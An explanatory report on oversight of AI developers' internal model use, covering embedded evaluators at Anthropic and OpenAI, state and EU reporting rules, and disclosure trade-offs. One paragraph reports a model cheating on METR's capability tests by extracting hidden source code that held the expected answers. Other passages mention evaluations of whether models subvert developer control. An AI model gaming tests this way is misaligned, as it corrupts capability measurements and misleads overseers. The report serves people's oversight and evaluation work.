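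Even honest figures may be impossible to compare. Anthropic estimates how much of its research Claude leads, OpenAI has counted agent workdays per human workday, and Google DeepMind has counted code changes that need a person. These measures can't be converted into one another. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) similarly argues that companies don't make standardized safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute.

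A shared measure of models' capabilities would help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's release of figures on its models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

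### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In September 2026, after that incident, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with nearly the same access as employees.

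Anthropic began giving METR access to its internal AI tools in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would get this access and publish the results of its risk assessments, and also named the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the METR team received company equipment and workspace. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), adds that the team can use nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto publication of the risk analysis.

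These terms are a clear improvement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic block publication entirely, though the company made no redactions. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat that evaluation as robust formal oversight.

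OpenAI announced its own program on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that studies models' internal workings). The table compares the best-documented terms at the two developers.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, with access close to that of Anthropic's risk team | Its risk assessments, with some redactions if Anthropic requires them |
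| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data and checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training); monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected alignment tests | Results for released models only |

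Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Apollo can explain publicly what it was unable to examine, but it can publish what an employee tells the team only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an unpaid six-week project. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. The public version has to leave out results about internal-only models, the models most relevant to internal AI research.

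Critics think OpenAI has fallen short of its promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organizations, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

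On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* quoted Apollo's head of research saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Transluce had already said that its access was not comparable to an employee's. These statements from the evaluators make it hard to argue that OpenAI has kept its chief executive's promise, though the pilots may still lead to something better.

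A more basic limitation for the internal-use scenario is that OpenAI's evaluators could all do excellent work without telling the public how fast OpenAI's research is going or how much compute it uses. Apollo is investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce is checking the quality of alignment tests, and METR plans to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and to test its monitoring. Goodfire mainly provides findings to OpenAI's own researchers.

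METR's assessment of Anthropic did address the pace of research, and METR had access to non-public information. Bot Mutiny notes that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free AI use. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that the conclusion rests partly on hidden evidence, but they can't check METR's reading of it. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Giving a second evaluator the same access could show whether it would reach the same conclusion.

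Even with access to a model, outside evaluators may be unable to measure its abilities reliably. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it tried to estimate how long a human would need for the software tasks that the model could complete with a 50% success rate. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It relied on the broader trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied to judge that the model could not fully automate AI research.

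### What the law requires

Legal duties have an advantage over inspection by invitation, which a company can withdraw. The three main sets of rules all cover internal use to some extent. The descriptions of duties below draw mainly on Charnock and colleagues.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In effect since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, with a start date of January 1, 2027 | Voluntary; published in July 2025 |
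| Regular duty | Publish a framework for managing risks, including those from internal use; send the state summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Publish a similar framework; send the state confidential summaries | Describe how a model has been used, including to develop other models |
| Trigger | Every three months for the summaries, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule | Every three months for the summaries | Normally, placing a model on the EU market |
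| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

SB 53 also requires the published framework to describe how the company reviews risks before it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". So a decision to use a model internally can trigger a review even if the company never plans to release it.

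None of this requires a developer to report how fast its research is going. In a summary of catastrophic risk, a developer can truthfully report that the risk is low while progress is accelerating, as METR's findings about Anthropic's July models suggest. The quarterly summaries also go to state officials, so a warning in them could reach a government without reaching the public.

The code's market trigger creates a different gap. The code is meant to help companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and lawyers can disagree about whether the Act covers a model that never leaves its developer. Apollo Research's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* describes a memo that gives arguments that the Act covers internal deployment, along with possible exceptions and objections. A company can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, though it still has to comply with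 the Act.

California's main duties are poorly suited to the strong version of the scenario. The duties to publish a framework and provide quarterly summaries apply only to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Google would remain covered whatever it did with its models. But an independent developer that sold nothing for a calendar year would no longer have these duties the next year. Safe Superintelligence has no product to sell, so it could train a very large model without reaching the revenue threshold.

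To sell shares to the public, Anthropic had to disclose more about its compute than any of these safety rules requires. Its prospectus included an estimate of the fraction of compute spending that went to serving customers. Securities law requires such information to protect public investors, so a private developer like OpenAI does not have to disclose its own split.

### Would disclosure help rivals?

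Developers reply that detailed disclosure would speed up their competitors. Anthropic described its redactions from METR's report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a strong reason to hide methods, since a rival that knew them could skip the developer's failed experiments.

Competition is a weaker reason to hide totals than to hide discoveries, because a rival that learns what share of a company's research compute goes to AI-driven work still doesn't know what that work discovered. Anthropic has published this figure for its own research, and it let METR freely share METR's highest-level conclusions about risk.

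Publishing totals can also do harm because, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, a company that sees a competitor move compute into internal research may feel forced to do the same. Leaving out technical details doesn't prevent this, since the total itself alarms the rival. They suggest publishing only high-level or normalized figures and giving sensitive details to regulators or to evaluators bound by confidentiality. Private reporting avoids most of the danger, but the public then has to rely on officials to act on what they read. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) raises the same concern about evaluators, whose work may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

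Evaluators' findings can also be published late. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. That is reasonable for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit, but a report on the pace of research contains nothing to fix, so delaying it would only make it out of date.

The release gap should be the easiest hidden quantity to disclose, because a company only has to give two dates and doesn't have to reveal its methods. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has introduced a 14-day wait before it can use newly trained frontier models for research. If the company records when each wait ends, an evaluator could use that date as the start of the gap.

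| Hidden quantity | Source that could reveal it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Release gap | A regular company report giving the date of first substantial internal use, which an embedded evaluator checks | No rule described here requires the date, and a model that never goes on sale has no end date |
| Research share of compute | Securities filings for public companies; for others, a breakdown of compute use that an evaluator checks | Private companies can keep it secret, and companies define research differently |
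| Research speed-up | An embedded evaluator with internal benchmark scores, compute records and access to staff | Redaction, and capability indexes that differ between companies |
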